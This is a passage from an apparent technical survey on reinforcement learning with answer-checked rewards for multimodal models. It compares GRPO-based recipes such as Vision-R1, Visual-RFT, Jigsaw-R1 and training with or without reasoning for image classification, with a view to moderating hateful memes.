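The reward in this recipe depends only on the answer, so it can improve reasoning only if good reasoning leads to correct answers more often than bad reasoning does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, put this into a formula. Let p be the share of sampled chains with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, and β the chance that a faulty chain does. For large groups, the average advantages are

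$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{faulty: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, training favours sound reasoning on average, and the push is stronger when the gap is wider.

In two-way classification the gap is narrow, because a faulty chain that ends in a guess is right half the time. Suppose half of the chains are sound and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time. The formula then gives these values:

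| Task | β | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, faulty | Faulty chains among rewarded answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | +0.90 | −0.90 | 0.1% |
| Four options | 0.25 | +0.66 | −0.66 | 22% |
| Two labels | 0.50 | +0.44 | −0.44 | 36% |

With two labels, the training signal is on average about half as strong as in the AIME case, and more than a third of the rewarded chains contain bad reasoning. For example, a meme's hateful meaning may depend on a pun. One chain explains the pun and answers "hateful". Another misses the pun, objects to something harmless in the background, and also answers "hateful". Both chains receive the same positive advantage, so GRPO makes both more probable, including the mistaken objection.

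In the extreme case, the model guesses on every question. A typical group of 16 then has about eight right guesses, with advantages of +1, and eight wrong ones, with advantages of −1. The resulting updates are substantial but carry no information about which reasoning was better. On AIME, a group of 16 random guesses would contain a correct answer only about 1.6% of the time, so guessing would usually produce no update.

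Disputed labels lower α and so narrow the gap further, because careful reasoning sometimes leads to a label other than the recorded one and then receives no reward.

GRPO can also fail to correct confident mistakes. If a model calls a hateful meme harmless in 95% of its attempts, there is a 44% chance that all 16 samples will be wrong, and GRPO then learns nothing from the meme. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of the method, because the model produces no successful attempts to reinforce on the problems that most need new reasoning.

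One remedy is to reward the reasoning as well as the label. DeepSeek tried a process reward model, which scores individual steps, but gave it up because steps are hard to define and judge, and the model is open to reward hacking. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports that process rewards reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy on arithmetic problems. But a program could check the reasoning in those problems because the generator that produced them recorded every correct step, and no such record exists for memes.

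Only experiments can show how much the weak signal matters in practice. Plain reinforcement learning fell short on hateful memes, and in image classification responses got shorter during training, unlike R1-Zero's, which got longer.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds to a model. It might teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above the reference model's, but a rise from 2% to 60% on a problem would fit either view.

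Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A problem with a 2% chance of success per attempt adds little to pass@1 but has a 99.4% chance of counting as solved at pass@256.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt (pass@1), but the starting models overtook them as attempts increased. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made models sample good reasoning more efficiently but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. They found that distillation, however, could add new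 patterns of reasoning from a stronger model.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Wen and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a stricter version of pass@k, which counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. On that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every k up to 1,024. Wen and colleagues checked far more answers, but relied mainly on a smaller language model to judge the reasoning.

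These results may differ because they concern different kinds of problem. Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning did not improve pass@128 on problems within that range. It did improve pass@128 on harder problems, by up to 42%, when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations and the base model could occasionally solve them. The models had only 100 million parameters and the problems were artificial, but this is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can extend an ability as well as stabilise it.

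Later work suggests that standard training also makes some new problems solvable, but that losses on other problems mask these gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Standard GRPO gets no signal when every answer in a group is wrong, so they used a variant that still penalises wrong answers.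 *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before a correct one is sampled.

Part of the apparent gain also comes from the model learning to put its answer where the checking program reads it. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any of a response's answer boxes, the base model's score rose on every benchmark. Training could raise a classifier's score in the same way if the untrained version often wraps its label in a sentence.

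In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined a 4-billion-parameter model whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points cut accuracy to 4.5%, so the gain did not come from visible second-guessing.

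After 256 attempts, the base model had solved 61.6%, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The trained model had evidently learned useful choices that its own pass@256 did not show. However, the combination's lead over the base model was within the margin of error, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not claim that training created reasoning the base model could never have produced.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, favour the narrower view. They followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but a simple probe of its internal activations became no better at detecting reasoning mistakes. The share of problems it solved within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues reported a narrowing. With so little room for improvement, this experiment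 could hardly have shown a large new ability. On balance, the evidence suggests that this kind of training mainly makes models more reliable on familiar problems, and extends their abilities somewhat where the base model already succeeds occasionally.

For a classifier, greater reliability may be enough. Pass@k means little with two labels, since random guessing would produce the correct label at least once in eight attempts for 99.6% of items, and a platform needs the first answer to be right. A model that recognises a hateful pun in 60% of its attempts would be far more useful if training raised that to 95%. If the model has never encountered the slur or symbol a meme depends on, rewarding correct labels does not directly teach it the meaning. Written explanations from a stronger model, or a definition in the moderation policy, could.

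## Carrying the recipe over to images and video

DeepSeek-R1 takes only text as input. To train a multimodal model the same way, a developer needs image questions with answers that a program can check. Written examples of good reasoning about images also help, but they are scarcer than worked solutions to mathematics problems. Three projects from early 2025 addressed these needs in different ways. Kimi k1.5 mixed text and image questions in one training run, Vision-R1 turned images into text so that DeepSeek-R1 could write the reasoning, and Visual-RFT used rewards designed for tasks such as finding objects.

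### Kimi k1.5: text and images together

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du et al., 2025) describes four training stages: pretraining on text and images, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a cold start on a small set of verified long chains of thought, and reinforcement learning. The last two stages both included questions with images. Moonshot used its own base model and did not disclose the model's size.

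Some of the image questions were about scientific diagrams and charts, or asked where a photograph had been taken. Others trained spatial and geometric reasoning with artificial scenes, which software can generate in any quantity. Moonshot also rendered documents and code as images so that the model would respond to text in a screenshot as it would to typed text. That skill matters for memes because their captions are part of the picture.

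The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Instead of GRPO, Moonshot used a form of policy mirror descent, which in each round maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model that began the round. For k sampled responses to a question x, the update follows

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[(r_j-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z_j,y_j\mid x)-\frac{\tau}{2}\nabla\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_j,y_j\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z_j,y_j\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right],$$

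where z is the reasoning, y the answer, r̄ the group's average reward and τ the strength of the penalty. Unlike GRPO, this does not divide by the standard deviation, so a single correct answer among 16 gets a weight of 0.94 instead of 3.87. A length term runs from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest, and wrong answers can incur the penalty but cannot earn the bonus.

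Moonshot tried to remove questions that a model could get right by guessing. It left out true/false questions and, unlike DeepSeek, multiple-choice ones. It also had a model guess answers without reasoning and dropped any question the model got right within eight tries. A question with two labels would almost never pass that filter, so the recipe excludes the kind of question a moderation classifier has to answer.

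For one part of the project, Kimi Team and colleagues did train two-label classifiers. They trained two reward models, on about 800,000 examples each, to judge whether a mathematical answer matched the reference. In spot checks, the model that classified answers directly was right 84.4% of the time, and the one that reasoned first was right 98.5% of the time. But comparing formulas is mathematical work, where a chain of thought tends to help most.

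Kimi k1.5 scored 74.9% on MathVista, one point above o1, and 70.0% on MMMU, about eight points below it.

### Vision-R1: reasoning from converted pictures

Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, first tried reinforcement learning alone, as DeepSeek had with R1-Zero. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open multimodal model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters, on about 10,000 visual mathematics problems. Its average on three benchmarks rose only from 49.6% to 50.7%. They then built a cold-start dataset of 200,000 examples without human annotators:

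1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, received a picture, a question and the answer, and wrote a description with some simple reasoning.
2. The same model read this text alongside the picture and wrote a fuller description, with the details needed for the question.
3. DeepSeek-R1 received only the description and the question, and wrote a long chain of thought.
4. The researchers discarded chains with wrong answers or obvious inconsistencies and paired the rest with the original pictures.

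Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to imitate R1's style of reasoning, but also made it worse at mathematics. Its reasoning chains became long, and the correct answers came mostly from the shorter chains. Huang and colleagues therefore capped responses at 4,000 tokens for the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with 16 samples per question, and at 8,000 tokens for the next 100 steps, with eight samples per question. The reward was 1 only if both the answer and the format were correct.

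| Training of the 7B model | Average response length (tokens) | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1,285 | 50.7% |
| Cold start only | 3,566 | 44.5% |
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning with a 16,000-token limit | 3,107 | 47.7% |
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning with a rising limit | 2,057 | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone, then reinforcement learning | – | 39.8% |

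The complete recipe raised the MathVista score from 68.1% to 73.5%, close to o1's. The last row of the table points to a risk in fine-tuning a classifier on bare labels before training it to reason.

Researchers still disagree about whether a cold start is worthwhile. In *WeThink*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a set of 120,000 questions about images from 18 datasets. Qwen2.5-VL-72B described each image, DeepSeek-R1 asked it for missing details, and R1 then wrote the questions. Fixed rules scored multiple-choice and fill-in answers, and a model scored descriptive ones. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on R1's reasoning chains lowered its average on six visual mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 31.7%, and shortened chains still lowered it to 36.7%. The older Qwen2-VL-7B, however, gained 3.5 points from the shortened chains. For the newer model, reinforcement learning alone worked better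 than reinforcement learning after a cold start. Imitating another model's style may do more harm to a model that already reasons fairly well.

### Visual-RFT: rewards for boxes and labels

Both projects relied heavily on mathematics. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, applied GRPO to recognising and locating objects, using Qwen2-VL models with two and seven billion parameters and no cold start. For classification, the reward was the usual 1 or 0 for the label plus a format reward. For detection, the model writes its reasoning and then a list of boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The program compares each box with the annotators' box by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Perfect overlap gives 1, and an overlap below a set threshold counts as 0. The reward is

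$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{IoU}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i + R_{\text{format}},$$

where r_i equals the confidence c_i if box i matches an object and 1 − c_i if it does not. Suppose a model draws one box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, and a second, false box with a confidence of 0.3. The overlap term is 0.4 and the confidence term is (0.9 + 0.7)/2, or 0.8. Unlike a yes/no reward, this one gives partial credit, so responses in a group rarely tie.

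The confidence term would be a poor choice for a moderation classifier, though, because it encourages overconfidence. If a box has a 70% chance of being right, reporting a confidence of 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while reporting 1 gives 0.7. With a squared penalty, 1 − (c − m)², where c is the reported confidence and m is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the average reward would be highest when the reported confidence equals the true probability.

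Liu and colleagues report their gains over the untrained model. The table also includes results for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Detection is scored by mean average precision, which combines precision and recall, and finding objects that are described indirectly is scored by average IoU. Both scores are out of 100.

| Task | Model | Untrained | Supervised | Visual-RFT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
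| Similar categories, 1 image each | 2B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
| Similar categories, 16 images each | 2B | 56.0 | 64.0 | 85.3 |
| Detection, 4 images per category | 2B | 19.6 | 25.2 | 40.6 |
| Detection, 4 images per category | 7B | 43.0 | 44.1 | 54.3 |
| Detection of unseen categories | 2B | 9.8 | 13.6 | 31.3 |
| Detection of unseen categories | 7B | 26.3 | 25.7 | 35.8 |
| Objects described indirectly | 2B | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
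| Objects described indirectly | 7B | 40.4 | 39.1 | 43.9 |

These are large improvements in perception from very little data, though smaller for the larger model. Liu and colleagues credit the thinking process, but their comparison changes both the training signal and whether the model reasons before answering. A model trained with the same rewards to answer directly might have done as well.

The supervised baseline was also weak. With one image per category, supervised fine-tuning cut accuracy on car models from 56.8% to 30.0%. *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with methods that adapt CLIP using four images per category. The best of these, PromptSRC, scored 91.3% on flowers and 93.2% on pets, ahead of the reinforcement-trained model's 71.4% and 86.1%. On aircraft, PromptSRC scored only 32.8%, while the reinforcement-trained model scored 74.8%. A small conventional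 classifier can still be more accurate on categories that CLIP already recognizes well.

### The limit set by perception

A mathematics problem in text contains everything the model needs, so a model that makes a mistake can reread the problem and correct it. With a picture, the language model receives only the vectors v that the encoder and projector produce. For a question q and reasoning z, the probability of a label y is

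$$p(y \mid v, q) = \sum_z p(z \mid v, q)\, p(y \mid z, v, q).$$

The picture enters this formula only through v. If a badge on a sleeve is too small to change v, the model gives the same label probabilities with or without the badge, however long it reasons. If half of such pictures contain the badge, and the badge alone makes them violations, no chain of thought can raise accuracy on them above 50%. Encoders rarely lose a detail this completely. An encoder may keep a faint trace of the badge that the language model doesn't use, and training can then teach the model to use it.

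Huang and colleagues give an example of how a good reasoner handles a missing detail. DeepSeek-R1 had to work from a description of a bar chart of infant mortality in Kiribati, and the description left out the values of the bars. R1 noticed that they were missing, wavered, and suggested 34.2 deaths per 1,000 births, apparently from memory. Someone who saw only that answer would have had no reason to doubt it. When the description included the values, R1 gave the correct answer, 40.1.

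Long reasoning can also drift from a picture that the encoder captured well. By the 2,000th token, the model is predicting from the image vectors and 1,999 tokens of its own text. If an early sentence misreads the caption, later sentences can build on the mistake without returning to the image. An outcome reward does little to prevent this when the final label is still correct. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) adds a training objective for selecting the relevant context and reports improvements over GRPO across 17 benchmarks of long tasks and multimodal questions. It attributes the gains to the objective, based on comparisons with adding the training data alone. This suggests that rewarding final answers leaves room to improve how models use their input, although the results don't measure drift directly.

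### Looking at the picture again

One remedy is to let the model request more visual detail while it reasons. *VisionThink* (Yang, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to start with a reduced image that uses a quarter of the usual visual tokens. The model can answer at once or write a request for the original image. Reducing the image makes little difference on most everyday questions but considerably hurts performance on charts and small text.

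The training reward is 1 for a correct answer, as judged by a language model that compares it with the reference, plus 0.5 for the correct format, minus a possible penalty of 0.1. Without the penalty, the model learned to request the large image every time. When the penalty applied to every correct answer that used the large image, the model stopped requesting it, because it could sometimes guess correctly from a blurry picture. Yang and colleagues therefore set the penalty according to the group's results:

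$$r = \frac{C_{\text{direct}}}{C_{\text{direct}} + C_{\text{high}}},$$

where C_direct is the number of correct answers from the small image and C_high the number after a request. If r is below 0.2, direct answers incur the penalty, and otherwise requests do. With one correct direct answer and nine correct answers after a request, r is 0.1 and training discourages guessing from the small image. With three and nine, r is 0.25 and training discourages the request.

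VisionThink can recover only the detail that its own first step removed, so its main benefit is efficiency, which matters a good deal for video. A single 2048 × 1024 image takes 2,678 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL. One minute of video at that size, sampled once per second, would take about 160,000 tokens if each frame used the same number. A system that processes only a few selected frames at full resolution could avoid most of these tokens, but it would first have to identify which frames matter.

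Cropping and rotating can make existing detail easier for the encoder to pick up. OpenAI's o3 does this, and Liu and colleagues trained open models to do it by writing code. Their 1,200 training examples used pictures with artificial rotation, blur, noise or changes in brightness. They rewarded the model for word overlap between its answer and the reference, and added a fixed reward for producing a code block, whatever the code did. Rewarding only correct code had led the model to settle on a few stock solutions. On 200 test questions, the seven-billion-parameter model gained 18.6 points in word overlap and 13.0 points in exact matches over its baseline. The researchers had deliberately damaged the test pictures, so the gain on ordinary uploads would probably be smaller.

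### Jigsaw-R1: training on visual puzzles

Unlike these remedies, the experiments in *Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written reasoning helps a model perceive images. They used jigsaw puzzles, which provide correct answers without human labels. The researchers cut photographs into pieces, shuffled them, and asked where two pieces had originally been relative to each other. They trained four small open models with GRPO, once to reason before answering and once to answer directly.

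A puzzle made from a photograph cut in two has only two possible answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 49.4% of the time with reasoning, no better than chance. Training raised this to 97.8%, and to 98.9% for direct answers. Rewards on two labels can therefore work very well when the labels are clean and the picture contains the answer, even though lucky guesses are also rewarded. The skill carried over only partly to other puzzles. With three pieces in a line, the trained model scored 61.7% with reasoning and 65.9% without, where chance is 50%. On a two-by-two grid, it stayed close to chance.

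Wang and colleagues then tested the models on four other benchmarks, covering counting, depth, spatial relations and basic visual patterns. These are the averages:

| Model | Reasoning, before training | Reasoning, after | Direct, before training | Direct, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.6% | 72.0% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.6% | 60.9% | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 53.9% | 60.0% | 66.2% | 67.7% |
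| InternVL2.5-2B | 43.4% | 56.7% | 61.1% | 71.0% |

In every row, the untrained model answering directly did better than the trained model that reasoned first. On counting vehicles, the largest model scored 92.5% answering directly before training and 66.0% reasoning first after training. Some commercial models of the time benefited from reasoning, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 63.0% with it and 56.2% without. So the result may reflect how little practice small open models had in reasoning about pictures rather than a general rule about perception.

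The written reasoning also became less informative. As the three-billion-parameter model's puzzle accuracy rose, GPT-4.1 rated its reasoning as less and less consistent with its answers. InternVL2.5-2B often wrote only the answer in the space for reasoning. A moderator reading such explanations could not assume that the label was based on them.

In these experiments, a cold start gave slightly worse results. Reinforcement learning alone brought the three-billion-parameter model to 73.2% with direct answers, compared with 69.9% when supervised fine-tuning came first. This agrees with WeThink but not with Vision-R1, whose mathematics problems require much longer derivations.

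### Recipes in 2026

Research in 2026 has extended the recipe from single answers to long sequences of actions. *Visual-RFT++* also trains models to search the web, rewarding search queries for their similarity to a reference query. It splits each interaction into one example per turn and rewards only the latest action in each.

*Long-MDR* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to multimodal research agents that use tools over more than 75 turns, with a context of 128,000 tokens. Early in training, such long attempts take a lot of compute and are mostly wasted, so the recipe starts with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own attempts and learns from a teacher's assessment of them. It then lengthens the tasks gradually, much as Vision-R1 raised its token limit. Another step restores variety when the model's attempts become too alike. These are research methods, not evidence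 of how any particular company trains its leading open model.

### Visual mathematics or perception?

The VisionThink experiments are a useful comparison because Yang and colleagues also trained a version that always received the full image. Its training questions covered general topics, so the results are not simply due to training on mathematics.

| Test | Untrained 7B | Trained, full image | VisionThink |
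|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 68.2 | 71.2 | 67.5 |
| MathVerse (visual mathematics) | 46.3 | 48.8 | 48.0 |
| MM-Vet (questions combining several skills) | 61.6 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| MMBench (general visual questions) | 82.6 | 82.9 | 80.0 |
| RealWorldQA (practical questions about photographs) | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.5 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 86.7 | 87.9 | 86.0 |

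With the full image, reinforcement learning added two to six points on mathematics and combined skills, but at most about one point on the tests closest to plain perception. Vision-R1's cold-start data had a similarly uneven effect on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, raising its MathVista score from 48.6% to 62.7% but its chart-reading score only from 83.4% to 83.9%. The model's score on a test of visual illusions and hallucination also rose, from 40.3% to 49.5%, so the benefit extended beyond mathematics.

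Visual-RFT and Jigsaw-R1 improved perception much more by rewarding it directly, on tasks where the untrained models were weak. A general reasoning model therefore can't replace training on the visual distinction a classifier needs to make.

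## Image classification: training with and without reasoning

Liu and colleagues credited Visual-RFT's gains to the model's thinking, but their comparison could not separate the effect of thinking from that of the rewards. In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) separated them by training the same models with GRPO twice, once to reason before answering and once to answer directly. On Visual-RFT's detection task, with four images for each of eight object categories, the two-billion-parameter model improved from 19.6 before training to 40.6 with reasoning and 43.7 without. The seven-billion-parameter model improved from 43.0 to 54.3 with reasoning and 55.0 without. The rewards were therefore enough to produce the whole gain.

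### Two prompts and two rewards

The main experiment used 11 public image datasets, covering everyday objects, pets, flowers, food, cars, aircraft, textures, scenes, human actions and satellite photographs. For each dataset, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B on four labelled images per class, without a cold start. Every question came with a list of candidate labels.

The reasoning prompt asked for the thinking process between one pair of markers and the final answer between another. The direct prompt ended with "Please directly output the answer." The rewards differed too:

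$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{format correct}] + \mathbb{1}[\text{extracted answer} = y^*], \qquad R_{\text{direct}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{whole output} = y^*],$$

where y* is the true label and 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Under the direct rule, "Siamese" earns 1 and "This cat is a Siamese" earns 0. The model can't add any reasoning without losing the reward, so no separate penalty for length is necessary.

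These are the accuracies in per cent, with supervised fine-tuning on the same images for comparison:

| Dataset | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning, reasoning | Reinforcement learning, direct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 88.6 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| DTD (textures) | 54.8 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 73.5 |
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 45.7 | 75.2 | 49.5 | 58.0 |
| Food101 | 77.5 | 75.8 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
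| ImageNet (objects) | 70.8 | 41.6 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| Flowers102 | 64.4 | 96.9 | 86.6 | 91.6 |
| OxfordPets | 73.9 | 85.8 | 87.2 | 86.1 |
| StanfordCars | 35.8 | 71.1 | 80.2 | 92.5 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 63.8 | 41.7 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 66.2 | 63.8 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| FGVCAircraft | 42.8 | 60.2 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| Average | 62.21 | 70.65 | 81.25 | 84.39 |

Reinforcement learning with reasoning raised the average by 19 points, and leaving out the reasoning added another three. Li and colleagues' figures show that training without reasoning won on nine of the 11 datasets, tied on aircraft and lost on pets, although they say it won on 10. Cars, satellite photographs and flowers account for three-quarters of its total lead. The 0.07-point difference on ImageNet means little because the models sampled their answers at random and Li and colleagues used a single random seed.

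They repeated the comparison with Qwen2-VL-7B on four of the datasets. Direct training led by 4.6 points (81.9% to 77.3%), compared with 7.4 points for the smaller model on the same datasets.

### Shorter responses and faster training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose. In image classification, by contrast, response length dropped sharply at particular training steps, and the accuracy reward jumped at the same time. The two-billion-parameter model's reasoning often shrank to "This is a photo of" followed by the class name, although it could have written more without a reward penalty.

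On ImageNet, supervised fine-tuning took 35 minutes, direct reinforcement learning 94 minutes and reinforcement learning with reasoning 1,587 minutes. GRPO has to generate several responses for every training question, which makes training slow when responses are long. Testing took 20 minutes for the fine-tuned model, 26 for the direct model and 30 for the reasoning model. The reasoning model was only slightly slower than the direct one, presumably because it had learned to write very little.

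### Transfer to other datasets

Training a classifier on one dataset with either kind of reinforcement learning usually made it better on others, even those with completely different labels, although fine-tuning often has the opposite effect. There were exceptions. For example, training on satellite photographs could lower accuracy on pets. Direct training generally transferred better, except to pets and aircraft.

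Li and colleagues also split each dataset in two, trained on one set of classes and tested on both:

| Training | Classes used in training | New classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 62.1% | 66.3% |
| Supervised | 67.4% | 70.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning | 81.2% | 79.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, direct | 83.4% | 81.9% |

They conclude that the model learns the fundamentals of classification from the rewards instead of memorising labels. Some of what it learns may be a general skill of comparing a picture with a list of names, which could improve even if the model's vision does not. In their measurements on textures, spatial questions and mathematics, training changed the language part of the model more than the vision part.

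### Reasoning after the answer

Why would writing a few sentences first make a classifier worse? Li and colleagues suspected that it interferes with learning. For an image x, reasoning z and label y, the log-probability of a response is

$$\log p(z \mid x) + \log p(y \mid x, z),$$

and GRPO applies the same advantage to both terms. The model practises choosing a label only after whatever reasoning it happened to write, which may be irrelevant or wrong.

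In a variant called Think-After-Answer, the model gives its label first and a brief explanation afterwards. The log-probability becomes log p(y | x) + log p(z | x, y), so the explanation can no longer affect the label. The rewards are the same as in the reasoning version. Answering first raised the seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the four classification datasets from 77.3% to 80.9%, compared with 81.9% for direct training. The order therefore seems to matter, but most of the improvement came from cars and satellite photographs, and accuracy on textures fell. On the spatial and puzzle tasks where Li and colleagues tracked accuracy rewards, the rewards also rose faster than when the model reasoned first.

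A second test separated the effect of reasoning during training from its effect during use. Li and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block at test time so that the models trained to reason would answer immediately. In the table, CVBench tests counting, depth and spatial relations, and PuzzleVQA contains abstract visual puzzles.

| Test | Model | Trained and tested with reasoning | Trained with reasoning, tested without | Trained and tested without |
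|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CVBench | 2B | 70.4% | 71.7% | 76.8% |
| CVBench | 7B | 80.4% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| PuzzleVQA | 2B | 52.5% | 62.9% | 70.9% |
| PuzzleVQA | 7B | 66.6% | 76.9% | 80.7% |
| MathVista | 2B | 44.9% | 41.9% | 48.8% |
| MathVista | 7B | 64.6% | 61.2% | 59.1% |

Switching off the reasoning recovered only 1.3 of the 6.4 points the smaller model lost on CVBench, so most of the harm had happened in training. It recovered about 10 of the 14 points the larger model lost on PuzzleVQA. Li and colleagues say that models trained to reason remain far behind even with the reasoning switched off, but the larger model's CVBench result contradicts this, because that model did best when it was trained with reasoning and then answered without it.

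### Where reasoning won

Mathematics was the clear exception for the seven-billion-parameter model. On MathVista, it scored 64.6% with reasoning and 59.1% when trained to answer directly. The difference was largest on word problems, where the scores were 68.3% and 56.5%. On the harder MathVision benchmark, they were 21.7% and 18.1%. These problems require calculations that are hard to complete in a single answer.

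The two-billion-parameter model benefited less from reasoning. Reasoning improved its results on word problems and MathVision, but direct training gave better results on MathVista overall. Its reasoning was often trivial, such as a statement that the length of a diagonal was needed, with no attempt to calculate it. Reasoning also helped when a model had to find objects from indirect descriptions that differed from its training data, though by the last measurement the difference was small, at 63.1% with reasoning and 61.8% without.

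Li and colleagues then trained the models with an Adaptive-Thinking prompt, which asked them to judge whether a problem needed thinking. The format reward accepted responses with or without reasoning. The models gave both kinds of response at first, but soon settled on one for each task. The smaller model stopped reasoning on every task, including mathematics. The larger one kept reasoning on mathematics and on 99.6% of CVBench questions, but stopped on puzzles.

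The results mostly matched the better of the two fixed methods and sometimes exceeded it. On PuzzleVQA, the larger model reached 85.1%, against 80.7% with direct training, although it wrote no reasoning in either case. That improvement must come from something other than choosing when to reason, such as the different prompt or the greater variety of responses early in training. The method also did not recognise the few difficult items in a stream of easy ones and reason only about those, which is what a moderation team would most want.

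### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

In one CVBench example, the trained seven-billion-parameter model had to count the rugs in a living room. Its reasoning described one rug by the coffee table and another by the fireplace and concluded that there were two. The model then gave the correct answer, one.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the conclusion from each chain of thought and compare it with the final answer. Mismatches were more common in puzzles than in classification. Where the two disagreed, the final answer was right much more often than the reasoning, as one would expect when the reward checks only the final answer. These final answers were still right less often than the model's answers overall. Li and colleagues suggest that training for consistency could improve accuracy, but they did not test this, and a mismatch might just be a sign of a hard question.

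### How weak was the supervised baseline?

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on four of the 11 datasets, including ImageNet, where it fell from 70.8% to 41.6%. Competent supervised training should not do this, so the 10.6-point average lead of reinforcement learning with reasoning over supervised fine-tuning probably overstates what reinforcement learning adds. Li and colleagues blame the long lists of labels in the prompts for ImageNet and SUN397. Without those two datasets, supervised fine-tuning averages 77.1%, reinforcement learning with reasoning 79.7% and direct reinforcement learning 83.2%, so the reasoning model's lead over the supervised one shrinks to 2.6 points.

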